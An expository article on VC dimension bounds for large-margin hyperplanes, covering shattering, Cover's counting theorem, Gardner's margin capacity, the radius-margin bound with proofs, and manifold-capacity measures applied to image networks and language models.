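# VC dimension bounds for large-margin hyperplane classifiers and their use as complexity measures in deep learning

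## VC dimension, margins and the error bound they feed

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers as the largest number of data points that the family can label in every possible way. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced it in the late 1960s as part of a theory of when a rule learned from examples will also work on new cases. It applies to any kind of classifier but is best known for its use with hyperplanes, the flat boundaries that split a space in two. The VC dimension of hyperplanes normally grows with the dimension of the space, but Vapnik showed that this growth stops if the hyperplanes must keep a wide distance, or margin, from the data. This result was a key motivation for support vector machines, a classification method that became standard in the 1990s, and researchers have since tried to extend it to deep neural networks.

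### Classifiers and their errors

Suppose a spam filter represents each email as a list of d numbers, such as the counts of d words. Each email is then a point x in d-dimensional space, with a label of +1 for spam and −1 for everything else. A hyperplane classifier has a vector w of d weights and a number b. It multiplies each coordinate of x by its weight, adds the results and b to get w·x + b, and outputs the sign of that sum. The points where w·x + b = 0 form the hyperplane, which is a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3.

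Training means choosing w and b using N labelled examples. The training error is the fraction of those examples that the classifier gets wrong. The true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, and the generalization gap is the true error minus the training error. We can't compute the true error directly, so we look for bounds on it.

The theory rests on one assumption, that the training examples and the new cases are all drawn independently from a single fixed source. The source can be anything, but the assumption can still fail. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of drug discovery, where chemists hand-pick the compounds they test, so the labelled compounds do not represent compounds in general.

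Training error can be misleading. For example, suppose points are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and those below one half are labeled −1 and the rest +1. A classifier that stores every training example and outputs +1 for any other point has zero training error, but its true error is one half, the same as tossing a coin. A useful theory has to distinguish this classifier from one that found the threshold, which training error can't do.

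### Shattering and the VC dimension

The theory distinguishes them by how many labellings a class of classifiers could have produced. A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, some classifier in the class gets all the labels right.

Lines in the plane shatter three points that form a triangle, because a line can produce each of the 2³ = 8 labellings. In two of them, all the points share a label, and a line that passes outside the triangle leaves them on the same side. In the other six, one point differs from the other two, and a line can separate that corner from the others.

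For any four points in the plane, there is a labelling that no line can separate. If one point lies inside or on the edge of the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them, so labelling it −1 and the others +1 gives such a case. Otherwise the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, whose diagonals cross. If the ends of one diagonal are labelled +1 and the ends of the other −1, a separating line would have to put the two diagonals on opposite sides, which is impossible because they share a point.

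The VC dimension, written h, is the size of the largest set of points that a class can shatter. For lines in the plane, h is 3. Lines can't shatter three collinear points, because no line separates the middle point from the other two. But they can shatter any three points that are not collinear, and one such set is enough.

The VC dimension h of hyperplanes in d dimensions is d + 1. It is at least d + 1 because a hyperplane can produce any labels of ±1 on the origin and the d points that lie one unit along each axis. If each weight equals the label of the point on its axis and b equals half the label of the origin, the classifier computes b at the origin and the point's label plus or minus a half at each axis point, so every sign is right. For the upper bound, any d + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the regions that the points of each group span) overlap. Burges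 (1998) proves in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* that a hyperplane can separate two groups only if their hulls do not meet, so no hyperplane can separate these two.

The VC dimension h can be larger or smaller than the number of parameters, although both equal d + 1 for unrestricted hyperplanes in d dimensions. Burges repeats an example due to Levin and Denker, in which a classifier with a single parameter α outputs the sign of sin(αx). For points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, the classifier produces any given labels if α/π is a whole number whose last digit is 1 and whose other digits, read from right to left, are 1 where the corresponding point has label −1 and 0 where it has label +1. It can therefore shatter any number of points, so h is infinite. Hyperplanes with a margin can have many parameters and a small h.

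### From counting labellings to an error bound

Start with a single classifier that somebody fixed before seeing any data. Its training error is an average of N independent outcomes, like the share of heads in N tosses, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray:

P(|training error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

With N = 10,000, the two errors lie within about 0.014 of each other with 95% probability.

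This bound does not cover a classifier that training selected for doing well on those same examples, such as the memorizer. If training can only choose among m classifiers, the chance that at least one of them has a large gap is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), so the right-hand side becomes 2m exp(−2Nε²). The guarantee now holds for all m classifiers at once (uniform convergence), so it holds for whichever one training selects. The bound on the gap depends on m only through its logarithm, so a choice among a million classifiers widens it only from 0.014 to about 0.030.

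There are infinitely many hyperplanes, though, so the bound can't depend on m. Vapnik and Chervonenkis removed m by imagining a second sample of N examples, a "ghost sample" that is never collected. If a classifier's training error is far from its true error, its error rates on the two samples will probably differ as well. The probability that some classifier in the class has a gap above ε between its training and true error is at most twice the probability that some classifier's error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2, provided Nε² ≥ 2. Hyperplanes that label all 2N points identically have the same error rates on both samples, so they count as one.

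The growth function Π therefore replaces m, where Π(N) is the largest number of distinct labellings that the class can produce on N points. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call this count the shattering coefficient, while Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, reserves "growth function" for its logarithm. If the class can shatter sets of every size, Π(2N) is 2^(2N) and its logarithm grows in proportion to N, so more data does not help.

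A finite VC dimension rules this out. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Sauer and Shelah published in 1972 and Vapnik and Chervonenkis a year earlier, states that a class with VC dimension h satisfies

Π(N) ≤ C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,h) ≤ (eN/h)^h

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of N, and the last step needs N ≥ h. For lines and four points the lemma allows 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15 labellings, and lines achieve 14 of the 16. For lines and twenty points it allows 1,351 labellings out of more than a million. There is nothing in between these two kinds of growth: either a class produces all 2^N labellings for every N, or its count eventually grows no faster than a fixed power of N.

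Vapnik's version of the argument puts the chance of a gap above ε anywhere in the class at no more than 4 Π(2N) exp(−ε²N). Set this equal to a small probability η, solve for ε, and use the lemma to replace ln Π(2N) with h(ln(2N/h) + 1). With probability at least 1 − η, every classifier in the class then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[ (h(ln(2N/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / N ]

The square root is the confidence term, which Burges calls the VC confidence. It depends on the number of dimensions and the number of parameters only through h.

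For hyperplanes in 100 dimensions, h = 101. With η = 0.05 and N = 10,000, ln(2N/h) is about 5.29, the numerator is about 640, and the confidence term is about 0.25. A hyperplane that makes no mistakes on 10,000 examples is therefore guaranteed only to have a true error of at most about 25%. With N = 1,000,000, the confidence term falls to about 0.03.

The bound becomes vacuous fairly quickly as h rises. Burges calculates that for N = 10,000 the confidence term exceeds 1, the maximum possible error rate, once h is more than 0.37N. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, counts a sample as small if N/h is below about 20. At N/h = 20, the confidence term is already about 0.48, close to the 0.5 error rate of random guessing between two classes.

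The constants depend on the derivation. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* gives an earlier form of the term with −ln η in place of −ln(η/4), which changes the example above by less than 0.001. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's simpler derivation gives a term about twice as large. Neither difference matters much compared with the bound's main weakness, which is that it has to hold for every possible source of data and for the worst classifier in the class. Real training methods don't usually produce the worst classifier. A large h therefore doesn't prove that a classifier will do badly. Burges gives the example of the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example and can perform well despite its infinite VC dimension.

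### Margin and radius

Hyperplanes in d dimensions have VC dimension h = d + 1, which can be enormous. A standard method converts the original measurements into a much longer list of features and looks for a hyperplane in that larger space. Vapnik's book mentions that a polynomial boundary of degree 4 or 5 on 200 measurements corresponds to a hyperplane in a space of about a billion dimensions. With h that large, no realistic N makes the confidence term small enough to be useful. Requiring a large margin can give a much smaller bound on h.

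In a two-dimensional example, two positive points lie at (3, 4) and (3, −4), and two negative points at (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). The vertical axis separates the two classes. Every point is 3 units from the axis, so the axis runs down the middle of an empty strip 6 units wide. The smallest circle enclosing all four points is centred at the origin and has radius 5.

The margin Δ is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest data point, here 3. The radius R is the radius of the smallest sphere that encloses the data, here 5. The radius-margin ratio is R²/Δ², here 25/9 or about 2.8. Changing the units from centimetres to inches changes R and Δ but not the ratio. The ratio is therefore more useful than the margin alone, because scaling up the data enlarges the margin without making the classes easier to tell apart.

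The margin can also be written in terms of the weights. The distance from a point x to the hyperplane is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the hyperplane, so we can always rescale them to make |w·x + b| equal 1 at the nearest point. The margin Δ is then 1/‖w‖, and the ratio R²/Δ² becomes R²‖w‖². Under this scaling, with R fixed, a wider margin is equivalent to smaller weights.

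Vapnik's radius-margin bound, proved in a later section, states that hyperplanes with margin at least Δ on data of radius R have VC dimension h ≤ min(⌈R²/Δ²⌉, d) + 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the margin is a tenth of the radius, the ratio is 100 and h is at most 101, the value in the worked example, whether the data has a hundred dimensions or a billion. In the four-point picture, the margin doesn't lower the bound, because the plane has only two dimensions. According to Vapnik's overview, the bound applies to hyperplanes that leave any point inside the strip unclassified.

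"Margin" has two meanings in the literature. Here, as in Vapnik's book, Δ is the half-width of the strip. Other sources use the full width, ρ = 2Δ, including *On the VC Dimension of Bounded Margin Classifiers* (Hush and Scovel, 2001), which writes the ratio as 4R²/ρ². Burges also uses the full width, but with the sphere's diameter instead of its radius, so his formula has no 4. All three versions give 25/9 in the four-point picture. Mixing the two definitions changes the ratio by a factor of four. For example, von Luxburg and Schölkopf write 4R²/ρ² but define ρ as the distance to the nearest training point. Their inequality still holds, but its ratio is four times larger than necessary.

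### Structural risk minimization

The error bound is the sum of the training error and a confidence term. A richer class of classifiers can fit the training examples more closely, which lowers the training error, but its larger VC dimension h raises the confidence term. Vapnik proposed minimizing the sum, a method called structural risk minimization. Before seeing the data, one arranges the classifiers in nested classes with growing VC dimensions. One then finds the classifier with the lowest training error in each class and keeps the one with the smallest sum. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* (Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, 1991) describes this as tuning the capacity of the classifier to the amount of training data.

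Here is a made-up case with N = 10,000 and η = 0.05:

| VC dimension h | Training error | Confidence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12% | 10% | 22% |
| 101 | 6% | 25% | 31% |
| 1,001 | 1% | 63% | 64% |

The method selects the smallest class, even though its classifier makes the most training errors. (Strictly, each of the three bounds should use η/3 so that all of them hold together, but this barely changes the numbers.) The classifier with 1% training error could well do best on new data. Because the confidence term is so loose, the method strongly favours small classes, and in practice people have mostly used the principle as a guide to which settings to adjust.

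Vapnik's neural network examples fit that reading. One can build the nested classes by adding hidden units, raising a ceiling on weight size (which leads to the weight decay penalty), or varying how much to smooth the input. On a set of postal digits with 9,709 training and 2,007 test images, he reports that a five-layer network trained only to reduce its training error misclassified 5.1% of the test images. A special form of weight decay reduced this to 4.1%, and smoothing the input reduced it to 3.95%. People misread about 2.5%. These are real gains, though one percentage point on that test set is only about 20 images, and Vapnik gives no values of the bound for these networks. The results support limiting capacity but are only weak evidence for the formula.

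The margin provides a similar way to control the capacity of hyperplane classifiers. For data of a given radius, the hyperplanes with a margin of at least Δ form nested classes as Δ shrinks, whatever the number of dimensions. As Vapnik describes it, a neural network designer first chooses the architecture, which fixes the confidence term, and then reduces the training error. A support vector machine on separable data instead holds the training error at zero and maximizes the margin to make the confidence term small. But structural risk minimization requires classes that are fixed before the data arrive, and the margin is known only afterward. Burges points out this flaw in the original argument, and fixing it required a different kind of bound.

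## Cover's theorem: how many labellings a hyperplane can separate

The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives only an upper bound on the number of labellings a class of classifiers can produce, but for hyperplanes the number is known exactly. Thomas Cover published the exact count in 1965, having already proved it in a report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964).

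Take hyperplanes through the origin, so that b = 0 and the classifier outputs the sign of w·x. Let S(N, d) be the number of labellings of N points in d dimensions that these hyperplanes can produce. Cover's theorem gives

S(N, d) = 2 [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and is zero if k is larger than n. The one condition is that the points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent (or all of them, if there are fewer than d). Moving the points around changes which labellings are separable but not how many.

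In his report, Cover traces the proof to the 19th-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli, who counted the regions into which hyperplanes cut a space, and lists several authors who had already applied it to linear classifiers. Cover extended the count to curved boundaries and worked out what it implies for random data.

### The proof

The argument is easiest to follow in weight space, where each weight vector w is a point in d dimensions. A data point x splits this space in two along the flat surface w·x = 0. Weight vectors on one side label x as +1, and those on the other side label it −1. N data points give N of these surfaces, all through the origin, which cut the space into wedge-shaped regions. Two weight vectors label every data point identically exactly when they lie in the same region, so the number of achievable labellings equals the number of regions.

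Adding a data point adds a surface that crosses some of the existing regions and misses the rest. If the surface misses a region, the corresponding labelling of the old points allows only one label for the new point. If it crosses a region, the surface splits it into exactly two pieces, because the regions are convex, and the new point gets a different label in each piece. The number of labellings therefore rises by the number of regions crossed.

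To count those, look only at the new surface, which is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions. The N old surfaces slice through it, still in general position, and divide it into S(N, d−1) patches. Each patch is the cross-section of exactly one crossed region. Therefore

S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1)

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) describes the same step in the space of the data. A labelling of the old points allows both labels for the new one exactly when some hyperplane produces that labelling and passes through the new point. Moving this hyperplane slightly one way or the other gives the new point either label. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the point removes one degree of freedom, which is why d − 1 appears.

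The starting values are simple. A single point has two labellings in any dimension. In one dimension, w is a single number and only its sign matters, so there are two labellings for any N. The recurrence then gives every other entry in this table as the sum of its left neighbour and the entry above that neighbour:

| | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 | N = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
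| d = 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| d = 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 22 | 32 |
| d = 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 52 |

Cover's formula matches the starting values, and it satisfies the recurrence because C(N−1, k) + C(N−1, k−1) = C(N, k), which is Pascal's rule.

### Hyperplanes with a bias

Most classifiers have a bias b, so their hyperplanes don't have to pass through the origin. Appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every point makes b the weight on that coordinate. A hyperplane with a bias in d dimensions is therefore a hyperplane through the origin in d + 1 dimensions, and the count is S(N, d+1), where the sum's last term is C(N−1, d).

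For four points in the plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those in which diagonally opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels. They are called the XOR patterns, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

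*Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that the same expression is an upper limit for any N points, in general position or not. It is therefore the growth function of hyperplanes, and it is smaller than the general lemma's bound. For twenty points in the plane, the lemma's bound is 1,351 labellings, but lines can produce at most 382.

### The threshold at two points per dimension

Dividing S(N, d) by 2^N gives the chance that a hyperplane through the origin can separate a labelling chosen at random. By Cover's formula, this equals the chance that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. If N is at most d, there are too few tosses to reach d heads, so every labelling is separable. If N = 2d, exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than d times in the 2d − 1 tosses, and each is equally likely to be that one, so the chance is one half.

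The fall around N = 2d gets steeper as the dimension grows:

| Separable share of labellings | N = d | N = 1.5d | N = 2d | N = 2.5d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10 | 100% | 91% | 50% | 15% |
| d = 100 | 100% | over 99.99% | 50% | under 0.1% |

Cover concluded that a linear classifier has a natural capacity of two random patterns per weight. He also showed that if randomly labelled points arrive one at a time until no hyperplane fits them all, the average number fitted is 2d.

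The VC dimension of hyperplanes through the origin is only d. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) explains that the VC dimension requires all labellings for just one favourable set of points, whereas capacity requires only half of the labellings but for almost every set. In general, neither number bounds the other. Suppose we first transform the data by sending every point in some region to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. The VC dimension is still d, because the favourable set can lie outside the region, but the capacity falls to zero, because no hyperplane through the origin can label a point at the origin.

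### General position and real data

For hyperplanes with a bias, general position means that no d + 1 points lie on a common hyperplane, so in the plane no three points lie on a line. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition, and random points whose coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution satisfy it with probability 1.

Real data often violate the assumption of general position. Measurements may be whole numbers or yes/no answers, some pixels may be black in every image, and records may repeat. For example, the eight corners of a cube represent every combination of three yes/no answers. Cover's formula with a bias gives 128 of the 256 labellings, but planes can produce only 104, because the four corners of each face lie on a common plane.

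If the points lie in a subspace through the origin and are in general position within it, the theorem still holds with the subspace's dimension in place of d. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds for points that are not in general position within the subspace they span. Let r be the dimension of that subspace, and s the largest number such that any s of the points are linearly independent. If 0 < s < r, the count lies strictly between S(N, s) and S(N, r). For the cube, after adding the coordinate for the bias, r is 4 and s is 3, so the count lies strictly between 58 and 128.

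They also treat data that lie on a curved surface inside a larger space, which is how many people think of images and sound. The capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any sizeable part of the surface spans. A curve that keeps twisting through ten dimensions has capacity 20, even though one number gives the position along it. Cover's formula can therefore be wrong with either the dimension of the space or the dimension of the surface. With the dimension of the space, it still gives an upper limit, because breaking general position can only reduce the number of separable labellings.

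### More features, and what separability is worth

Cover's count applies to any boundary that is linear in its adjustable parameters, including a hyperplane in the space of features that a feature map produces. For example, no line separates the XOR patterns on the four points (±1, ±1). Adding the product of the two coordinates as a third feature makes them separable, because the product is +1 on one diagonal and −1 on the other.

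The capacity rises with the number of features. With ten measurements, a hyperplane with a bias has 11 weights and a capacity of 22. With all products of up to two measurements there are 66 weights and a capacity of 132, and with up to three there are 286 weights and a capacity of 572. Kernel methods can use a very large number of features without writing them out, because they compute the dot products between feature vectors directly from the inputs. A wide neural network layer has a similar effect. If the last hidden layer has at least N units, and the feature vectors of the N training examples are linearly independent, the final linear layer can fit any labels.

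The extra features must not be redundant, though. Häberle and Bölcskei study scattering networks, which are convolutional networks with fixed rather than learned filters. They prove that the features put almost every set of inputs in general position if and only if no sizeable region of the input space maps into a lower-dimensional subspace. They also find that pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs, generally reduces the capacity.

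When N is at most d, a hyperplane fits random labels as easily as true ones, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything. The same problem affects linear probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's internal features to find out what the network represents. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite several studies in which probes scored well on random control tasks, partly because the features had so many dimensions.

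Cover called a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that fit the training data label it +1 and others label it −1. By the argument in the proof, this happens for S(N, d−1) of the S(N, d) separable labellings. If N is less than d, every labelling leaves the new point ambiguous, so the training data never determine its label. For large d, almost all new points stay ambiguous up to N = 2d. Beyond that, the ambiguous share is about 1/(N/d − 1), which is a tenth at N = 11d. At N = 3d, random labels are almost never separable, but when they are, about half of new points are still ambiguous.

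Cover noted that his analysis ignored that real patterns cluster by category and that training methods tend to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between the classes. Requiring a margin takes the second into account.

### Capacity at a given margin

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner worked out in 1988 how many random points a hyperplane can separate with room to spare. In her setting each coordinate of each input is +1 or −1 at random, so every input has length √d, and the labels are random too. The weight vector has length 1, which makes w·x a distance. The hyperplane must put every point on its correct side, at a distance of at least κ. As d grows, this goes from almost always possible to almost always impossible at a sharp value of N/d:

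α(κ) = 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below κ. At κ = 0 the formula gives Cover's value of 2.

Gardner used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) credits Shcherbina and Tirozzi with the later proof. Stojnic's *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013) gives a simpler proof, which also suggests where the formula comes from. A weight vector chosen without looking at the data gives each point a normally distributed score. Some scores fall short of the required κ, and the bracket in the formula is the average squared shortfall per point. Adjusting d weights can make up a total squared shortfall of about d, so N times the bracket can be at most d. If κ is large, nearly every point falls short, the average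 is close to 1 + κ², and the capacity is close to 1/(1 + κ²).

Here the margin Δ is κ and the radius R is √d, so the radius-margin ratio R²/Δ² in Vapnik's bound is d/κ². Dividing it by d allows a direct comparison:

| Margin κ | Random points per dimension, α(κ) | Radius-margin ratio per dimension, 1/κ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
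| 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

When the margin is small, the ratio in Vapnik's bound exceeds the dimension, so the dimension sets the bound, at about one point per dimension. Gardner's figure can be larger because it describes a typical labelling, which is easier to separate than the hardest one.

For large margins the two columns almost agree, so the worst-case ratio is only slightly pessimistic for random data. The ratio applies to points chosen to be as easy as possible to shatter. If d/κ² points of length √d are all at right angles to each other, a hyperplane can separate any labelling of them with margin κ. Random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so almost as many of them can be separated at the same margin. With a million dimensions and a margin of a tenth of the radius, both calculations give about 100 points.

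Gardner's formula also gives a baseline for the margin under random labels. A hyperplane can separate 500 points in 1,000 dimensions under practically any labelling, but with random labels the widest possible margin is only about 1.03, or 3% of the length of the inputs. A much wider margin on the real labels would suggest that the labels are related to the inputs. The 3% figure applies only to inputs with independent coordinates, so for real features it is safer to shuffle the labels and measure the margin again.

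### From points to whole classes

An image classifier has to give the same label to every photograph of a dog, so it must separate clouds of points. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, call each cloud a manifold and extend the capacity to manifolds. If each of P classes in a d-dimensional feature space gets a random binary label as a whole, the manifold capacity is the largest P/d at which a hyperplane can usually separate the classes by label.

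If every class shrinks to a single point, the capacity is 2, as before. At the other extreme, each class fills an entire flat D-dimensional subspace. A hyperplane can keep such a class on one side only if it is parallel to the subspace, which removes D of the weight vector's degrees of freedom. P classes remove PD of them, leaving d − PD to separate P points. Cover's threshold then gives P = 2(d − PD), or a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D). With D = 10, that is about one class per ten dimensions, even though each class contains infinitely many points. Real classes have limited extent and lie between these extremes. Chung and colleagues show that the capacity depends mainly on the classes' effective radius and effective dimension, both computed from the points that determine the separating hyperplane.

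Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured this capacity in AlexNet and VGG-16, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They drew 50 classes at a time and fed the images through each network. As a baseline, they shuffled the images between classes, making each class a random collection. With M images per shuffled class, the capacity is about 2/M, or 0.002 for 1,000 images.

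At the pixel level, the real classes were no more separable than the shuffled ones. By the last layers their capacity was about ten times the baseline, and most of the gain came near the end of the network. In AlexNet, for the images that the network scored highest in each class, the effective dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The same architecture with random weights showed very little improvement, so the gain comes from training. Direct numerical tests of separability agreed well with the capacities calculated from the theory.

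*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applies these direct tests to language models. It samples 20 examples per class and tests 51 random labellings of the classes at each candidate number of feature dimensions, searching for the critical dimension at which half of the labellings are separable. The capacity is the number of classes divided by this critical dimension.

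More recent work mostly uses a variant that keeps the features and classes fixed, projects the features onto random subspaces, and finds the smallest subspace dimension at which the classes are still separable in about half of the projections. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes this measure as an average-case version of the support vector machine.

Chun and colleagues used this capacity measure to follow a language model through a chain of reasoning. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning 256 nested true/false expressions, which it solved 99.2% of the time when it worked step by step and 59% of the time when it had to answer at once. For each step, they grouped the model's internal activations by whether the correct result was true or false. The capacity of the two groups rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, fell back quickly, and rose again, less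 strongly, when a later step needed that result. By contrast, the accuracy of linear probes stayed above 90% through the next two steps, when the capacity had already dropped to near its random baseline. The same pattern appeared in two other models, though all three were fairly small and the tasks had a fixed structure.

High capacity on the training classes doesn't guarantee features that are useful for other classes. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained networks of five architectures on the ten image classes of CIFAR-10 and tested how well their features separated the classes of CIFAR-100, which are different. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on CIFAR-10 often differed markedly on CIFAR-100. Those with a lower effective dimension tended to do worse on CIFAR-100, although a lower dimension makes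 the original classes easier to separate when the other geometric measures are held fixed.

They then compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 ImageNet architectures. The newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but the older set transferred better to new classes for the architectures where it had higher effective dimension and higher "utility" (another of their geometric measures).

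Training accuracy and feature quality can also improve at different rates. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on test data only much later, and then quite suddenly. They trained networks on modular addition, combining permutations and a parity task, and tracked the critical dimension of the last layer's features throughout training. The features improved gradually, even during the long period when test accuracy barely changed. The final linear layer had fitted the training examples before the features were good enough to support a rule that also worked on new ones.

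## The radius-margin bound and its proof

Gardner's formula gives the number of randomly placed points that a hyperplane can usually separate at a given margin. Vapnik's theorem bounds the number of points that hyperplanes can shatter at that margin, even when the points are placed as favourably as possible. The proof takes a few lines if the hyperplanes pass through the origin, but it is harder with a bias term. Vapnik had published the theorem by 1982, but a complete proof of his version appeared only in 2001.

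### What the theorem covers

Take any set of points in d-dimensional space that fits inside a sphere of radius R. The classifiers are hyperplanes surrounded by a strip that extends at least Δ to each side. A point beyond the strip gets the label of its side, and a point inside the strip gets no label. These hyperplanes shatter k points if, for each of the 2^k labellings, one of them puts all k points outside its strip and on the correct sides. In this sense of shattering, the VC dimension h of the hyperplanes on such a set satisfies

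h ≤ min(⌈R²/Δ²⌉, d) + 1

The bound h ≤ d + 1 holds because ordinary hyperplanes in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, and requiring a margin adds no new labellings.

The bound depends on the classifier giving no label inside the strip. If it assigned +1 to every point there, it would be an ordinary hyperplane classifier with its boundary at one edge of the strip, and h would be d + 1 whatever the margin. Burges therefore states the theorem for "gap tolerant classifiers", which give no label inside the strip or outside the sphere.

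Mount (2015), in *How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?*, points out that the textbook definition of VC dimension assumes every classifier labels every point, so the theorem needs a wider definition. Ivanov, Jung and Naszódi (2026), in *The VC Dimension of Partial Concept Classes via Radon's Theorem*, use the modern version, which is based on partial concept classes. A classifier in such a class may leave some points unlabelled, and the class shatters a set only if it can produce every labelling of the whole set. Ivanov et al. trace the idea back to Vapnik.

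A bound on h in this sense is not yet a guarantee about errors on new data.

### Hyperplanes through the origin

Assume first that b = 0 and the sphere is centred at the origin. Two sets of lecture notes, *Complexity bounds for separating hyperplanes* and *Margin Theory*, prove this case.

Suppose the hyperplanes can shatter the points x₁, …, x_k with margin Δ, and pick any labels y₁, …, y_k, each +1 or −1. Some weight vector w of length 1 then satisfies

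y_i (w·x_i) ≥ Δ for every i

because w·x_i is the distance from x_i to the hyperplane, with a sign for the side. Adding up the k inequalities gives

w·(y₁x₁ + … + y_kx_k) ≥ kΔ

The dot product of any vector with a unit vector is at most that vector's length, so the signed sum y₁x₁ + … + y_kx_k must have length at least kΔ for each of the 2^k labellings.

Now choose the labels by tossing a fair coin for each point. The squared length of the signed sum is the sum of all the terms y_i y_j (x_i·x_j). When i and j differ, y_i y_j is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the term averages to zero. When they are the same, the term is the squared length of x_i, which is at most R². The average squared length is therefore at most kR². At least one labelling does no better than the average, but every labelling needs a squared length of at least k²Δ². Hence k²Δ² ≤ kR², or

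k ≤ R²/Δ²

The signed sum behaves like a random walk, in which most of the steps cancel. If 400 points lie at distance 1 from the origin, a typical signed sum has length about 20. A hyperplane that separated all 400 points correctly with a margin of 0.06 would need a signed sum of length at least 24. So for any such 400 points, some labelling has a margin of at most 0.05.

The bound is tight for hyperplanes through the origin, because the mutually orthogonal points used in the comparison with Gardner's formula attain it. If k such points lie at distance R from the origin, then for any labeling, the sum of the points multiplied by their ±1 labels has length R√k. A weight vector in the direction of that sum classifies every point correctly with margin R/√k.

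*Margin in Abstract Spaces* (Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric reading of the same condition. Hyperplanes through the origin can shatter a set of points with margin Δ exactly when, for every labelling, replacing each point x labelled −1 with −x gives a set whose convex hull is at least Δ from the origin. Equivalently, every combination c₁x₁ + … + c_kx_k whose coefficients have absolute values adding up to 1 must have length at least Δ. Linear independence, which lets hyperplanes produce every labelling in Cover's theorem when N is at most d, requires only that these combinations are not zero.

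### Adding a bias

With a bias, the inequality for each point becomes y_i (w·x_i + b) ≥ Δ. Summing these inequalities adds the term b Σ y_i. If most labels are +1, a large b can satisfy the summed inequality even when the signed sum of the points, Σ y_i x_i, is short, so the inequality no longer gives a lower bound on the length of that sum.

The extra term is zero if half the labels are +1 and half are −1. Ivanov and colleagues use this to get a short proof. They divide 2n points into n pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member gets +1 and which gets −1. The signed sum is then a sum of n differences with random signs. Each difference is at most 2R long, so the average squared length of the sum is at most 4nR². The sum must be at least 2nΔ long, so n can't exceed R²/Δ², and the number of points can't exceed 2R²/Δ². When R²/Δ² is 100, their theorem gives a bound of 202, compared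 with 101 from Vapnik's.

The extra factor of two comes from bounding the length of every difference by 2R. Two points are that far apart only at opposite ends of a diameter, and for large k the best arrangement has all pairs only about 1.4R apart.

Hush and Scovel get the exact constant by averaging over all balanced labellings. Once y_i is fixed, the other k − 1 labels have to add up to −y_i, so the average of y_i y_j is −1/(k−1), where coin tosses gave zero. Moving all the points together doesn't change a balanced signed sum, so we can put the origin at the average of the points. The dot products between different points then add up to minus the sum of the squared lengths, and the average squared length of the signed sum is

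k/(k−1) × (‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_k‖²)

The bracket is at most kR². No location has a smaller mean squared distance to the points than their average, so the mean squared distance from the average is no larger than from the centre of the sphere, which is at most R². The signed sum must be at least kΔ long, so k²Δ² ≤ k²R²/(k−1), or

k − 1 ≤ R²/Δ²

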